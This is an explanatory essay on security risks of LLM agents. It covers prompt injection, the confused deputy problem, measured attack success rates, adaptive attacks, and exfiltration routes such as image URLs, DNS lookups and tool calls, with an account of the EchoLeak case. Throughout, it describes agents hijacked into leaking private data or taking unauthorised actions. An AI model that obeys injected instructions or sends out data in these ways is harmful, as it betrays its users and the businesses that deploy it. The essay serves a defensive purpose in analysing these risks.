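# Data theft, inference and manipulation through the open-ended prompts of LLM agents

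## What an LLM agent accepts and returns, compared with a fixed-function API

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text. An LLM agent is such a model connected to tools, such as a search engine, a mailbox or a database, so that it can look things up and act as well as write. Companies use agents to answer customers, sort mail, write code and query their own records. Much of that work used to go through narrower software, which accepts a few set requests and returns a few set kinds of answer. An agent accepts almost any text and can answer it, or act on it, in almost any way. Attackers exploit that freedom to take private data, plant false data and cause unauthorised actions. Some of these problems have existed as long as databases have, while others come from the agent's openness.

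### Vocabulary

A language model handles text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, measured an average of roughly four to five characters per token. The tokens a model can produce make up its vocabulary. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens. The model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, and the software around it picks one, usually with some randomness.

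The context window is all the text the model reads at one step: its instructions, the conversation so far, documents, and results from tools. The term is also used for the limit on that text. OpenAI's *unrolling the codex agent loop*, which describes the company's coding agent, defines the context window as the maximum number of tokens for one run of the model, counting both input and output.

A tool call is a request that the model writes and other software carries out, so the model never accesses a database directly. The request names a tool and supplies the details. The surrounding program runs the tool and, as the software developer Simon Willison explains, passes the result back to the model. The model then reads the longer context and writes either another tool call or a final answer. This cycle is called the agent loop. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely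 enough agreed upon definition*, uses it to define an agent: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." OpenAI notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls before it returns to the user.

An application programming interface, or API, is the older way for one program to use another. *Guidelines for API Protection for Cloud-Native Systems* (Chandramouli and Butcher, 2025), written for the US standards institute NIST, defines an API as a collection of commands, or endpoints, that operate on data. A fixed-function API accepts only predefined requests and returns only predefined kinds of answer. Other APIs accept free text, including those through which companies sell access to language models.

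### A shop's order service

Suppose a shop wants to let customers check their orders. It could build a fixed-function API with a single endpoint. A request contains an eight-digit order number, and the response is one of five statuses: received, packed, shipped, delivered or cancelled.

A shop could instead deploy an agent. The customer writes a message in their own words, and the agent queries the customer database, reads the returned rows and writes a reply. The database holds names, addresses, payment details and old correspondence. A shop would want an agent because it can help someone who has lost their order number and remembers only that the parcel contained a blue scarf for their sister.

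*Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities* (Heusser and Malacaria, 2010) uses a measure of disclosure that works for any program, including each version here. The most a program can disclose about a secret in one run, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outputs an observer can tell apart. A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A call that returns one of five statuses can therefore disclose at most log₂(5), or about 2.3 bits.

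Programs often leak much less than their ceiling. Heusser and Malacaria give the example of a password check, which has two possible answers and so a ceiling of one bit. If the password is a random 64-bit string, a single guess yields about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ bits on average, because the answer is almost certain to be "wrong". *Model Counting Modulo Theories*, a 2015 thesis, shows that a program reaches its ceiling only if the secret alone determines the output and all outputs are equally likely. In real shops, order statuses are not equally likely. If four orders in five are delivered and the rest divide evenly among the other statuses, an answer from the order API carries about 1.1 bits on average.

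Each token in an agent's reply is one choice out of 200,000, so it carries at most log₂(200,000), or 17.6 bits. A reply of 300 tokens can therefore carry at most about 5,300 bits. The choice of model barely changes this limit. *The African Language Tax* (2026), which compares tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens), covers vocabularies from 100,000 to 250,000 tokens. Across that range, the limit only rises from about 5,000 to 5,400 bits.

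A sensible reply carries far less information than the ceiling, because nearly every string of 300 tokens is gibberish and English is predictable. *LLMZip* (2023) cites an older estimate by Cover and King of at most 1.3 bits per character. Scheibner and colleagues, who used language models to predict long texts, argue that the figure for such texts may be less than half a bit. Three hundred tokens are about 1,350 characters, so these rates give roughly 700 to 1,750 bits. For a short reply, I lean towards the upper part of that range, because the lowest rates appear only after thousands of characters of context. Much of the information in a reply is in its greeting and phrasing and has nothing to do with anyone's records.

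Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the branching factor of Llama-2 and Llama-3 models, meaning the effective number of plausible next tokens. Training a model to follow instructions cut it by a factor of two to five overall, and from as much as 12 to 1.2 at the start of a reply. This does not lower the figure further, because the measurement holds the prompt fixed. A model with a branching factor near one writes nearly the same reply each time it reads the same context, but the reply can still change completely when the database row in that context changes, and the row is what an attacker wants. If anything, a model that varies little copies out a record more reliably.

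Even the 700 bits available at the rate for ordinary prose could hold a dozen sixteen-digit card numbers, which take at most 53 bits each.

Attackers can also send more than one query, and *Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) gives a lower bound on how many they need. For a secret with K equally likely values, an attacker who learns I bits about it per query, and who accepts a probability ε of failing, needs at least ((1 − ε) log₂K − 1) / I queries. To get the card number with a 10% chance of failure, an attacker would need at least 21 queries through a channel that leaked 2.3 bits per query, while a single free-text reply can contain the whole number. In the paper's experiments on seven models, attackers who adjusted each query to the previous answer needed about a thousand queries when they saw only the reply, about a hundred when they also saw token probabilities, and a few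 dozen when they saw the model's written reasoning. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, so the counts are a poor guide to current models, but the inverse relation between the leak per query and the number of queries needed is more likely to hold.

The kind of information an agent can return matters at least as much as the amount. A caller would need almost 2,300 calls to get 5,300 bits from the order API, and would receive only order statuses, because the code never puts an address in the output. The agent's reply can contain an address, a card number or a sentence from someone's complaint.

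### Three places where an interface can be open

The order agent is open-ended in what customers may ask, what it may return and what it may do, and each of these is a separate design decision.

*LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to LLM systems, observes that chatbots amplify prompt injection, in which a model treats an attacker's text as an instruction, by accepting any input. The order API's only field takes eight digits, so an attacker can't enter such text.

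An LLM agent's reply is only its most visible output, and a filter on that reply misses leaks through the others. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in LLM agents, traces leaks through the queries an agent writes, the details it passes to tools, the notes it saves to memory and the messages it sends to other agents.

The agent can also take a wider range of actions than the order API, which performs one lookup. It writes its own database queries, and if the shop adds a refund tool or a mailbox, it can combine those with the lookup in sequences no developer specified. Lahjouji and Colaco note that agents often hold broader permissions than any single task requires, so one misdirected step can have effects far beyond the request.

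A system can be open in one of these respects and closed in the others. A mail sorter that reads any email and outputs one of five folder names accepts free text, but each output can carry at most 2.3 bits, the same as the order API. A button that generates a written sales summary takes no input but returns free text.

### What a tester can enumerate

A tester can check the order API case by case, using the caller's own order number, someone else's, one that does not exist, and a malformed one. There are a hundred million possible eight-digit inputs, but the code handles them in a few branches.

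For small programs, software can also prove a limit on how many different answers a function can return. Heusser and Malacaria's method, applied to the order API, would call the function six times on arbitrary secret values, assume that the first five answers all differ, and assert that the sixth repeats one of them. A model checker, a tool that searches a program's possible executions, then either finds a counterexample or proves that none exists up to a given number of loop repetitions. In some cases it can also show that this number covers every execution. Heusser and Malacaria ran such checks on four reported leaks in the Linux kernel, and in three of them proved that the official patch had closed the leak. The code samples were only 63 to 237 lines long, and one check took an hour and 39 minutes, so these results don't show that the method could certify a whole online shop.

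For the agent, by contrast, a tester can only try a sample of messages and report how often something went wrong. A customer message of 200 tokens can take about 10¹⁰⁶⁰ forms, and the model has no short list of branches that sorts them into cases. Random sampling can also produce different replies to the same message, and each tool result changes the context for the next step.

An early experiment in *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shows how misleading a sample can be. The researchers gave a commercial web agent a credit card number and built a fake shop to collect it. The agent gave up the private data in all ten trials when it reached the shop through a Reddit post, but in none of the ten when it was given the shop's address directly. A tester who had tried only the direct link would have seen no leaks. Agents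 have changed a great deal since then, and the exact figures apply to that system, but it is still difficult to know which route to test.

### Attackers and harms

Three kinds of attacker matter for the order agent. A user types to it directly and may be a customer with a real order or someone posing as one. An outsider never talks to the agent but writes something it reads, such as a delivery note, a product review or an email to the shop. Li and colleagues treat this outsider as the threat that most distinguishes agents from plain chatbots. An observer can learn from what the agent handles without writing anything. A company that supplies one of the agent's tools sees the requests sent to that tool, and an employee with access to the logs sees more.

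One person can have several of these roles. Lahjouji and Colaco also separate attackers by intent, since a tool supplier may follow every rule and still try to learn more than it should. Their most useful distinction is between attackers who see only the final answer and those who also see the intermediate steps.

Research has concentrated on attacks that enter through the user's conversation with the agent, a route that ordinary chatbots share. Of the 74 papers counted in *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), 56.8% used this route, while 24 papers used tool responses and 17 used retrieved documents. These figures describe what researchers studied, and real attackers may distribute their efforts quite differently.

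The harms come down to four:

- **Exfiltration** moves private data to someone who should not have it. The agent puts another customer's address in a reply, or in a web request that an outsider can read.
- **Inference** deduces protected information from answers that do not state it. "I can't discuss that order" confirms that the order exists, and a caller may learn a hidden figure by subtracting one permitted total from another.
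- **Poisoning** plants false or hostile content in data that the agent will rely on later. A forged note about a change of address could sit in its memory until the customer's next order.
- **Unauthorised action** uses the agent's own powers for something nobody with the right to approve it has approved, such as a refund to the attacker's account.

### How fixed-function APIs fail

All of these harms can occur without a language model. *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), a ranking by the software security project OWASP, draws on test data from more than 2.8 million applications. Broken access control ranks first. On average, 3.73% of the applications tested had at least one weakness of this type. Injection, in which input text runs as a command, ranks fifth.

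Chandramouli and Butcher describe how such failures arise, and most of them could happen to the order API. The developer may forget to check who is asking, so that anyone who types the next order number sees a stranger's status. The check may run against the wrong identity. Or the check may work but the response may include too much, such as an internal debugging field containing the customer's address. If the service returns the error "permission denied" for other people's orders and "not found" for numbers that do not exist, a caller can also work out which orders are real. Those two errors raise the number of distinguishable outputs from five to seven, and the ceiling from 2.3 bits to 2.8, because the measure has to count everything an observer can see.

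The most dramatic failure is SQL injection, which exploits SQL, the language programs use to query databases. If a developer accepts any string as an order number and pastes it into a query, a caller can send a string that contains SQL commands, and the database will run them. Chandramouli and Butcher give the example of a name field that accepts up to 100 characters, a rule that an attack can satisfy. OWASP classes SQL injection as infrequent but high in impact.

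Because APIs also have flaws, a fair comparison considers what an agent's openness adds to existing risks. One difference is that an API's failures are easier to repair. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists SQL injection as a problem with mature defences and prompt injection as an open one, which in agents can also arrive through tools and memory. A missing permission check or an extra field departs from the API's intended behaviour, so a developer can find it, fix it and test the fix. When the order agent writes a stranger's address into a reply, it breaks no rule about the form of its output, because the shop asked for free text. SQL injection turns an order-number field into an open-ended interface to the database, whereas the order agent has such an interface from the start because it needs one to answer customers in their own words.

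## Why an agent can take an attacker's text as an instruction

Prompt injection, in which a model treats an attacker's text as an instruction, can be direct or indirect. In a direct injection, the attacker types the text to the agent, and in an indirect one, the attacker is an outsider who leaves the text in something the agent will read later.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives an example from recruitment in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the NCSC published in December 2025. A recruiter's software asks a model to score whether a CV meets the requirements of a job. One candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to approve them for interview, and the model does so. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 describes the same attack by email. Hidden text in a message tells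 the agent to forward a month of internal correspondence, and the agent reads it when the user asks for a summary of the inbox. The attacker doesn't need to know whose inbox it is, so they can send the same email to a thousand people.

Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in September 2022, by analogy with SQL injection. In 2023 Kai Greshake and colleagues described the indirect form, which became more dangerous as developers connected models to mailboxes and databases. David C notes that OWASP now ranks prompt injection first among attacks on applications built on language models.

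### Jailbreaks and lies

People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes them by whose intentions the attacker works against. In a jailbreak, the user works against the model's designer, usually to get harmful content the model would otherwise refuse to write. In a prompt injection, an attacker works against the user, for instance to steal their files or send email in their name.

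That definition fits indirect injection well but direct injection poorly, because in a direct injection the user is the attacker. OpenAI's definition, reported in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, also covers direct injection, as a user's attempt to override instructions that rank above their own. A customer who talks the order agent into an undeserved refund has overridden the shop's instructions but hasn't jailbroken the model, which has no general reason to refuse refunds. Training a model to refuse harmful requests gives limited protection against injection because most injected requests, such as forwarding a message or updating an address, are things the agent routinely does for legitimate users.

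False information is a separate problem from hidden instructions. If a candidate invents a degree, the model still scores the CV as the recruiter asked, but the score is wrong because the data are. The hidden line in the other CV changes the model's task. The distinction is less clear when the false statement is about procedure, such as a delivery note stating that the shop automatically refunds late parcels. The note contains no command, yet an agent that treats this as true may issue the refund.

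### How a database keeps data out of its commands

SQL injection works because the database receives the developer's command and the caller's text as a single string. Nothing in the string marks which characters came from whom, so the database runs all of it as SQL.

A parameterised query avoids this by sending the two parts separately. For the order service, the developer writes a template with a placeholder:

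`SELECT status FROM orders WHERE number = ?`

The database first parses the template and determines that the command will search one table, compare one column and return one field. It receives the order number only after it has finished parsing, and uses it as a value to compare. If a caller sends a string full of SQL commands, the database looks for an order with that string as its number and finds none.

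This protection works however cleverly the caller writes, because it doesn't depend on recognising an attack. A reviewer can confirm it is in place by checking in the code that each query handles outside values this way.

The fix took a long time to spread, however. David C recounts that SQL injection dates from the 1990s and peaked around 2010, when many websites already relied on SQL but few had dealt with the risk. A decade of breaches then led to better defaults, and such attacks are now rare. The NCSC worries that companies are building language models into most of their software with similar neglect of the risk, and that this time there is no equivalent of the placeholder.

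### Why a language model has no such boundary

When the order agent answers a customer, the model receives the shop's instructions, the customer's message, some database rows and perhaps a delivery note as one sequence of tokens. In David C's words, "there is only ever 'next token'", so the model has no separate stage for parsing the shop's instructions and fixing what it will do before the delivery note arrives.

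Developers use special markers to show a chat model where their instructions end and a tool's results begin, and they train the model to give the instructions priority. But the markers are tokens too, and they affect the output only through what the model has learned about them. A well-trained model is unlikely to follow an instruction that arrives through a tool, but it still can, whereas a database cannot execute a value that arrives through a query placeholder.

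Even with better labels, an agent would still have to decide which sentences to act on. That depends on who wrote the sentence and what the user wants, and often the wording gives no clue. "Leave it with the neighbour" is information for the order agent but an instruction for the courier. Users sometimes want an agent to follow requests in fetched text, as when they ask it to deal with whatever the plumber's email requests, so a model that ignored all such requests would be safer but much less useful.

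Rahman and Kim (2026) show how this confusion works in *The Framing Gap*. They asked an agent to summarise a web page, gave it a dummy secret, and told it never to send the secret anywhere except one trusted address. The agent could either finish the task or send data out. It therefore had private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally, a combination Willison calls the lethal trifecta. They also ran a clean version of each hostile page, and counted an attack as successful only when the agent leaked the secret on the hostile page but not on the clean one.

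OpenAI's GPT-4o initially resisted all ten kinds of plainly worded attack it was tested on. One kind was then reworded in eight ways that would have the same effect. Some versions presented the secret as a routine field in the data the agent was preparing, and others made the attacker's address look like the trusted one. With two of these versions, GPT-4o leaked the secret in all 20 trials.

Rahman and Kim conclude that the model followed the injected text because it took the text as part of the description of its task. To test whether the new wording had instead persuaded the model to disobey its confidentiality rule, they deleted the rule. If it had, the attacks should have become much more successful, but the average leak rate across the rewritten attacks rose only from 31.9% to 38.1%. That increase is smaller than the difference between two runs of an identical set-up (31.9% and 40%),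 so the rule had very little effect. The model also stopped leaking the secret when the page called it a credential, so its caution seems to have depended more on the attacker's vocabulary than on its instructions.

GPT-4o is an old model, so these percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The test without the rule still separates an injection from a jailbreak, because the attacker had hardly any refusal to overcome.

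### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy described a similar problem in 1988, in a compiler on a shared computer. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics, and the same directory held the billing file. One user named the billing file for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it. The user had no right to change that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's rights.

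Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy, meaning a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority on their behalf. His remedy was to tie each permission to the specific resource it covers. The user gives the compiler a file along with their own right to write to it, and the compiler uses that right for the debugging output and its own right for the statistics. A user who has no right to write to the billing file can't pass one to the compiler, so the compiler can't write the debugging output there.

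David C argues that a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy". The argument runs as follows:

1. An application built on a language model puts the developer's instructions and untrusted content into one prompt.
2. The model has no inherent way to tell them apart, because it only predicts the next token.
3. Detecting attacks, marking some text as data and training models to put instructions first all impose a distinction on a technology that lacks one. They lower the chance of a successful attack without ruling it out.
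4. An agent's tools give it powers that the writers of the untrusted content don't have.
5. Anyone whose text reaches the model may therefore be able to use those powers, and the developer cannot remove that possibility by improving the model.

David C therefore advises developers to assume that an injection could do as much damage as an attacker with direct access to the agent's tools. They should limit that damage with ordinary code and consider not using a language model for the job if the remaining risk is too high.

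The agent's problem is similar to that of Hardy's compiler, but worse. The compiler always had a separate record of which file name came from the user, so Hardy could attach the user's permission to that name. An agent composes a refund request from everything in its context, and nothing in the finished request records whose words led to it. Several architectural defences add such records outside the model.

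The third premise is the most open to dispute. A model might lack a built-in boundary and still learn one so well that failures almost never happen. Nothing in next-token prediction separates grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones either, yet current models hardly ever make a grammatical mistake. David C's wording allows for this, since he claims only that injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* notes that OpenAI made a similar admission in the same month. The premise does establish that nobody can conclude from a model's design that a given input is safe, so developers have to measure how often failures happen.

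### Falling success rates

Measurements from 2026 offer the optimists considerable support. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, reports that the model's largest gains in agent safety were in resistance to prompt injection. Boris Cherny of Anthropic, in a post that Willison (2026) quotes, called it "our least prompt injectable model yet" and was more excited by this than by any of its other test scores. The Decoder reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios.

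If attack success rates continue to fall, the missing boundary between instructions and data may stop mattering in practice. People similarly rely on strong passwords even though an attacker could guess one on the first attempt.

The most informative common test comes from the security firm Gray Swan, which runs public competitions to hijack agents. Gray Swan selected 1,804 submitted attacks that worked on several models and replays them in 37 scenarios. The attacks aim to cause harm that is hard to undo, such as leaking private data, deleting files or making payments. The set is fixed, so the attacks don't adjust to the model under test. Two other tests in the table use attackers that learn. OpenAI trained a model, GPT-Red, to find attacks, and Digital Applied (2026) reports Anthropic's results against attackers who adapt over 200 attempts in each coding scenario.

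| Model | Attacks | Attempts | Success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Gray Swan, fixed | 1 / 15 | 0.1% / 1.0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, fixed | 1 / 15 | 0.4% / 4.8% | Anthropic |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gray Swan, fixed | 15 | 9.2% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-Red, indirect | average over attempts | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
| Claude Fable 5 | adaptive, coding only | 200 per scenario | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
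| Claude Opus 4.8 | adaptive, coding only | 200 per scenario | 2.09% | Digital Applied |

Gemini 3.7 Flash did best among the models from other developers in Gray Swan's test, and most of the rest failed between 24% and 53% of the time within 15 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate for direct attacks was about 0.05%. Its much higher rate for indirect attacks fits the account above, because a chat message comes from a known party with a known rank, while the user may or may not want the agent to act on text in a tool result.

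Newer models continue the trend. Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test, according to its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026). Even a cheap model can now be fairly resistant. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's frontier models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use, though it did worse than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on Gray Swan's test. On November 9, Anthropic announced Fable 5.2, the successor to Fable 5.1 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

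How often attacks succeed depends heavily on the type of task. Within 15 attempts, Gray Swan's attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 4.1% of the time when the agent operated a graphical interface, by looking at a screen and clicking, but 0.3% of the time in coding and 0.0% when it called tools directly. Most of Haiku 5.5's remaining weakness is also in graphical interfaces. An average over all three types hides most of this difference, so a company can judge its own risk better from the figure for the kind of agent it runs.

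### What a fixed set of attacks can measure

A low attack success rate on a fixed set of attacks shows only that a model resists those attacks. In Rahman and Kim's first experiment, ten plainly worded attacks succeeded 19.5% of the time against Llama 3.1 8B, 10% against GPT-4o mini and 0% against GPT-4o, so the rate fell as the models got stronger. But the rewritten attacks succeeded against GPT-4o 40% of the time on average in the first of the two runs. Rahman and Kim caution that these averages depend on the wordings they chose, and that the same is true of fixed-wording tests in general.

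Gray Swan's test has a version of this problem. In July, The Decoder reported that attacks on Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time. In September, Anthropic reported 4.8% for the same model, though nobody had reported the model getting weaker. Between the two reports, Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its results. It had also begun testing with filters that pass some requests to an older model. The added attacks are the more likely explanation for the increase, because the newer Fable 5.1 failed about equally often with and without that handover.

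Anthropic itself warns that fixed sets of attacks "can provide a false sense of security". Its browser test reuses attacks that testers first developed against the older Opus 4.7. Some still work on more recent models without Anthropic's additional safeguards, and attacks developed against those models would presumably succeed more often.

### Attackers who adapt

An adaptive attack is tailored to the defence it faces. Nasr and colleagues describe it as a loop in which the attacker tries several texts, scores them by how close the model came to the desired behaviour, and uses the best ones to write the next batch. A program can run this loop using search or reinforcement learning, or a person can run it by hand. The researchers used both programs and people, including more than 500 participants in an online competition.

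In a test of 12 published defences, adaptive attacks beat most of them more than 90% of the time, although most had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Two of the defences were spotlighting, which marks trusted text with special delimiters and tells the model to pay attention to it, and prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted content so that the model doesn't lose track of the request. Attack success rates against these two were as low as 1% with a standard set of attacks, but an automated search raised them above 95% for both. Human participants found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on prompt sandwiching.

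This result also shows that attacking a model is unlike guessing a password. An attacker can learn from a near miss against a model and write a better attempt, whereas a failed guess at a random password reveals almost nothing except that the guess was wrong. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence that can be beaten by running a cluster of graphics processors for a day does not provide the same kind of security as cryptography, where an attack may need more computation than anyone can supply.

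The test deliberately favoured attackers, giving them ample computing power and, in some cases, access to the model's internals. Some of the 12 defences were meant for jailbreaks, and the tests varied between defences, so the percentages can't be used to rank them. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the exact system they are targeting and risk detection each time they try. These are good reasons to expect fewer successful attacks in practice, but they don't support the original claims of near-zero success rates, which the defences' developers got by testing against weaker attackers.

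A year later, agents resist attacks better than the results of Nasr and colleagues alone would suggest. Developers now test their models against adaptive attackers, and the rates in the table for coding agents are far below 90%. Part of the gain may come from the safeguards around the models. In *The Framing Gap*, the ChatGPT product did not leak the secret in any of the 48 valid trials, while GPT-4o without the product around it did. Rahman and Kim could not determine why. They also found that a separate model, asked only whether a text was an injection, caught every rewritten attack with no false alarms, but they had written those attacks to fool the agent, not the detector.

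Other defences in the same study did less well. A published method of training models to resist injection let 32.5% of the rewritten attacks through, and separating the channels for instructions and data let 38.8% through. A confidentiality rule that banned disclosure "in any form" stopped all of them, but 48.8% got through when the researchers replaced that phrase with a list of specific behaviours. David C is sceptical of blocklists because an attacker has endless ways to rephrase a forbidden sentence.

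Jailbreaks show a similar pattern. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested three Claude models and found that fixed ways of disguising a request now almost always fail, and that most remaining successes come from attackers who adapt.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails once can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 1% chance per attempt, 100 attempts give 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With a 0.1% chance, reaching about 63% takes 1,000 attempts.

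The assumption that attempts are independent can be badly wrong. Suppose an attack succeeds 1% of the time on average because one company in a hundred has a set-up that always fails, while the other 99 always resist. The chance of success against a single company then stays at 1% even after 100 attempts. Real results fall between this case and full independence. For Opus 5 on Gray Swan's test, a rate of 0.4% per attempt would give 5.8% over 15 independent attempts, which is not far above the measured 4.8%. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, did much better than independence predicts. VentureBeat reports that, without safeguards, attacks on it through a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time at the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Independent attempts would have reached 78.6% by the eighth and near certainty long before the 200th. Some scenarios were probably easy to attack and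 others very hard. With safeguards, the figure after 200 attempts was 57.1%, and in a coding environment all 200 attempts failed.

Changing the wording between attempts can also make repetition more effective than the formula predicts. Rahman and Kim wrote five versions of one attack on GPT-4o, with success rates from 0% to 100% and an average of 52%. Three independent attempts at 52% would have an 89% chance of at least one success. Trying three different versions picked at random would raise that to about 96%, because the attacker would never repeat a wording that had already failed.

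Attackers can also spread their attempts over many victims, which makes it less important whether each attempt succeeds independently of the others. If an email has a 0.1% chance of hijacking each agent that reads it, sending it to 1,000 agents will hijack one on average, whether or not the outcomes are correlated. Correlation affects only how the successes are distributed. They might be spread fairly evenly across mailings, or most mailings might hijack no agents and a few might hijack dozens.

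Defenders can partly control how many attempts an attacker gets. David C recommends logging failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need to refine an attack and may be visible while doing so. Logging works less well against someone who refines the attack on their own account with the same public model and sends the victim only the finished version.

The NCSC's argument still largely holds, though its force now depends more on what the agent can do than it did when most attacks succeeded. An attack success rate of one in a thousand would be acceptable for a mail sorter whose worst mistake is choosing the wrong one of five folders. That rate would be too high for an agent that can pay refunds from the shop's account, because it will handle thousands of messages and an attacker needs only one of them to work.

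## How private data leaves through an agent's outputs

An attacker who has hijacked an agent still needs a way to receive the data, so exfiltration depends on what the agent can send as well as what it reads. A hijacked agent could open every file in a company without leaking anything if no outsider could observe the effects.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025) warns in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that an attacker can easily steal data from any agent that can access private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can communicate externally.

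Suppose the order agent can query the customer database, read delivery notes and open web pages. An attacker writes a delivery note that instructs the agent to look up another customer's address and include it in a request for a page on the attacker's website. The agent has permission for each step.

Removing any of the three capabilities breaks the route:

- If the agent can see only order numbers and statuses, the note may still hijack it, but there is no address to steal.
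- If the agent reads nothing that outsiders write, the attacker can't give it the instruction.
- If the agent can't open web pages or send anything else to an outsider, the address stays in its context window.

Each removal also takes away something the shop wanted. The agent has to read delivery notes to answer customers' questions about them, it needs an address to deal with a misdelivered parcel, and it needs web access to check the courier's tracking page.

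The shop has fewer options when the attacker is a customer typing to the agent. An agent that talks to customers always has two of the three capabilities, because it reads untrusted messages and its replies can carry data out. The shop can still limit which private data the agent can access, for instance by making the database return only the logged-in customer's rows.

Breaking the trifecta prevents data theft but not all other harms, since a hijacked agent with no way to communicate could still delete an order. Willison notes that when researchers report a leak of this kind, the vendor usually closes the outgoing route. Outgoing communication is often the easiest capability to remove, but an agent tends to have more outgoing routes than its developers expect.

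### Output channels

An output channel is anything an outsider can observe that depends on what the agent knows. The most obvious one is the agent's reply. If the order agent includes a stranger's address in its reply, the user can read it. A caller of the order API, by contrast, can learn only which of five statuses an order has, unless the code has a bug.

Links and images are less obvious ways for data to leave. A web address can contain extra text after the domain name, such as a search term. The server receives the whole address and usually logs it. When an agent's reply contains an image, the chat window requests that image as soon as the reply appears. A hijacked agent can write a card number into the address of an image on the attacker's server, and the user's browser then sends the number to that server when it requests the image. Researchers call such an attack zero-click because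 the user doesn't have to do anything. An ordinary link needs a click, unless a messaging app fetches the page to build a preview. With the order API, fixed code in the shop's web page determines which images to load, and the word "shipped" can't change their addresses.

The agent also writes the details of each tool call, which the tool's operator can read. To check on a late parcel, the order agent might send the courier's tracking tool the customer's phone number and complaint along with the tracking number. The courier then has data it didn't need, without any attack. A fixed-function service would send only the fields its developer chose, and callers couldn't add others.

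An agent can leak data even through a message to its own user. Willison, in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, describes a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork in 2026. The agent could email its user without asking for approval, and those emails could contain images from outside servers, so data left when the user opened the message.

An agent that opens web pages can send data out in the addresses it requests. Making the tool read-only doesn't prevent this because, as dyb points out in *The Read-Only Lie*, the request itself carries information outward. In a related flaw in ordinary software, called server-side request forgery, an attacker makes a company's server request an address of the attacker's choosing. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) argue in *Silent Egress* that the agent version is more powerful. The attacker doesn't need to know the tool's request format,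 because they can describe what they want in plain language and the agent will write the request. The order API, by contrast, contacts only the servers that its developer wrote into the code.

Some of these requests are invisible to the company whose data is leaking. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when it was connected to a user's Gmail. A hidden instruction in an email made the agent search the inbox and open a web address containing what it found, which worked every time in the researchers' tests. Because the request came from the agent's servers, the user's browser and the company's monitoring software might have recorded nothing.

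Domain-name lookups can leak data even when the web request that follows fails. Before a program connects to a website, it looks up the site's numerical address in the domain name system. Other servers pass the query along to a name server controlled by the domain's owner, who can log the exact name. A name can have up to 253 characters, so a single lookup can hold several card numbers. A firewall that blocks the connection but permits the lookup would still let the data out. The order API always looks up the same few names, whatever the caller types.

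### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using an employee's emails, files and chats. Outsiders can't use Copilot, but they can email the people who do. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, gives the account of Aim Labs, the research group that found it. The attack worked as follows:

1. An outsider sent an employee an email with instructions in it. Microsoft used a classifier to screen for prompt injection, but the classifier missed this email.
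2. The employee later asked Copilot an ordinary work question. Copilot searched for relevant material, and the email was among the results.
3. Copilot followed the instructions, selected sensitive information from its context window and wrote it into the address of an image in its answer.
4. The employee's screen tried to load the image. Microsoft allowed images only from a list of approved domains, but a Microsoft service on that list would fetch outside pages on request, and it forwarded this one.
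5. The attacker's server logged the address, including the data.

Anything in the context window could have leaked, including the chat history and any document Copilot had retrieved. The employee would have noticed little. Reddy and Gujral (2025) say in *EchoLeak* that the attack looked like a broken link or image, and that the email also stopped Copilot from citing it as a source.

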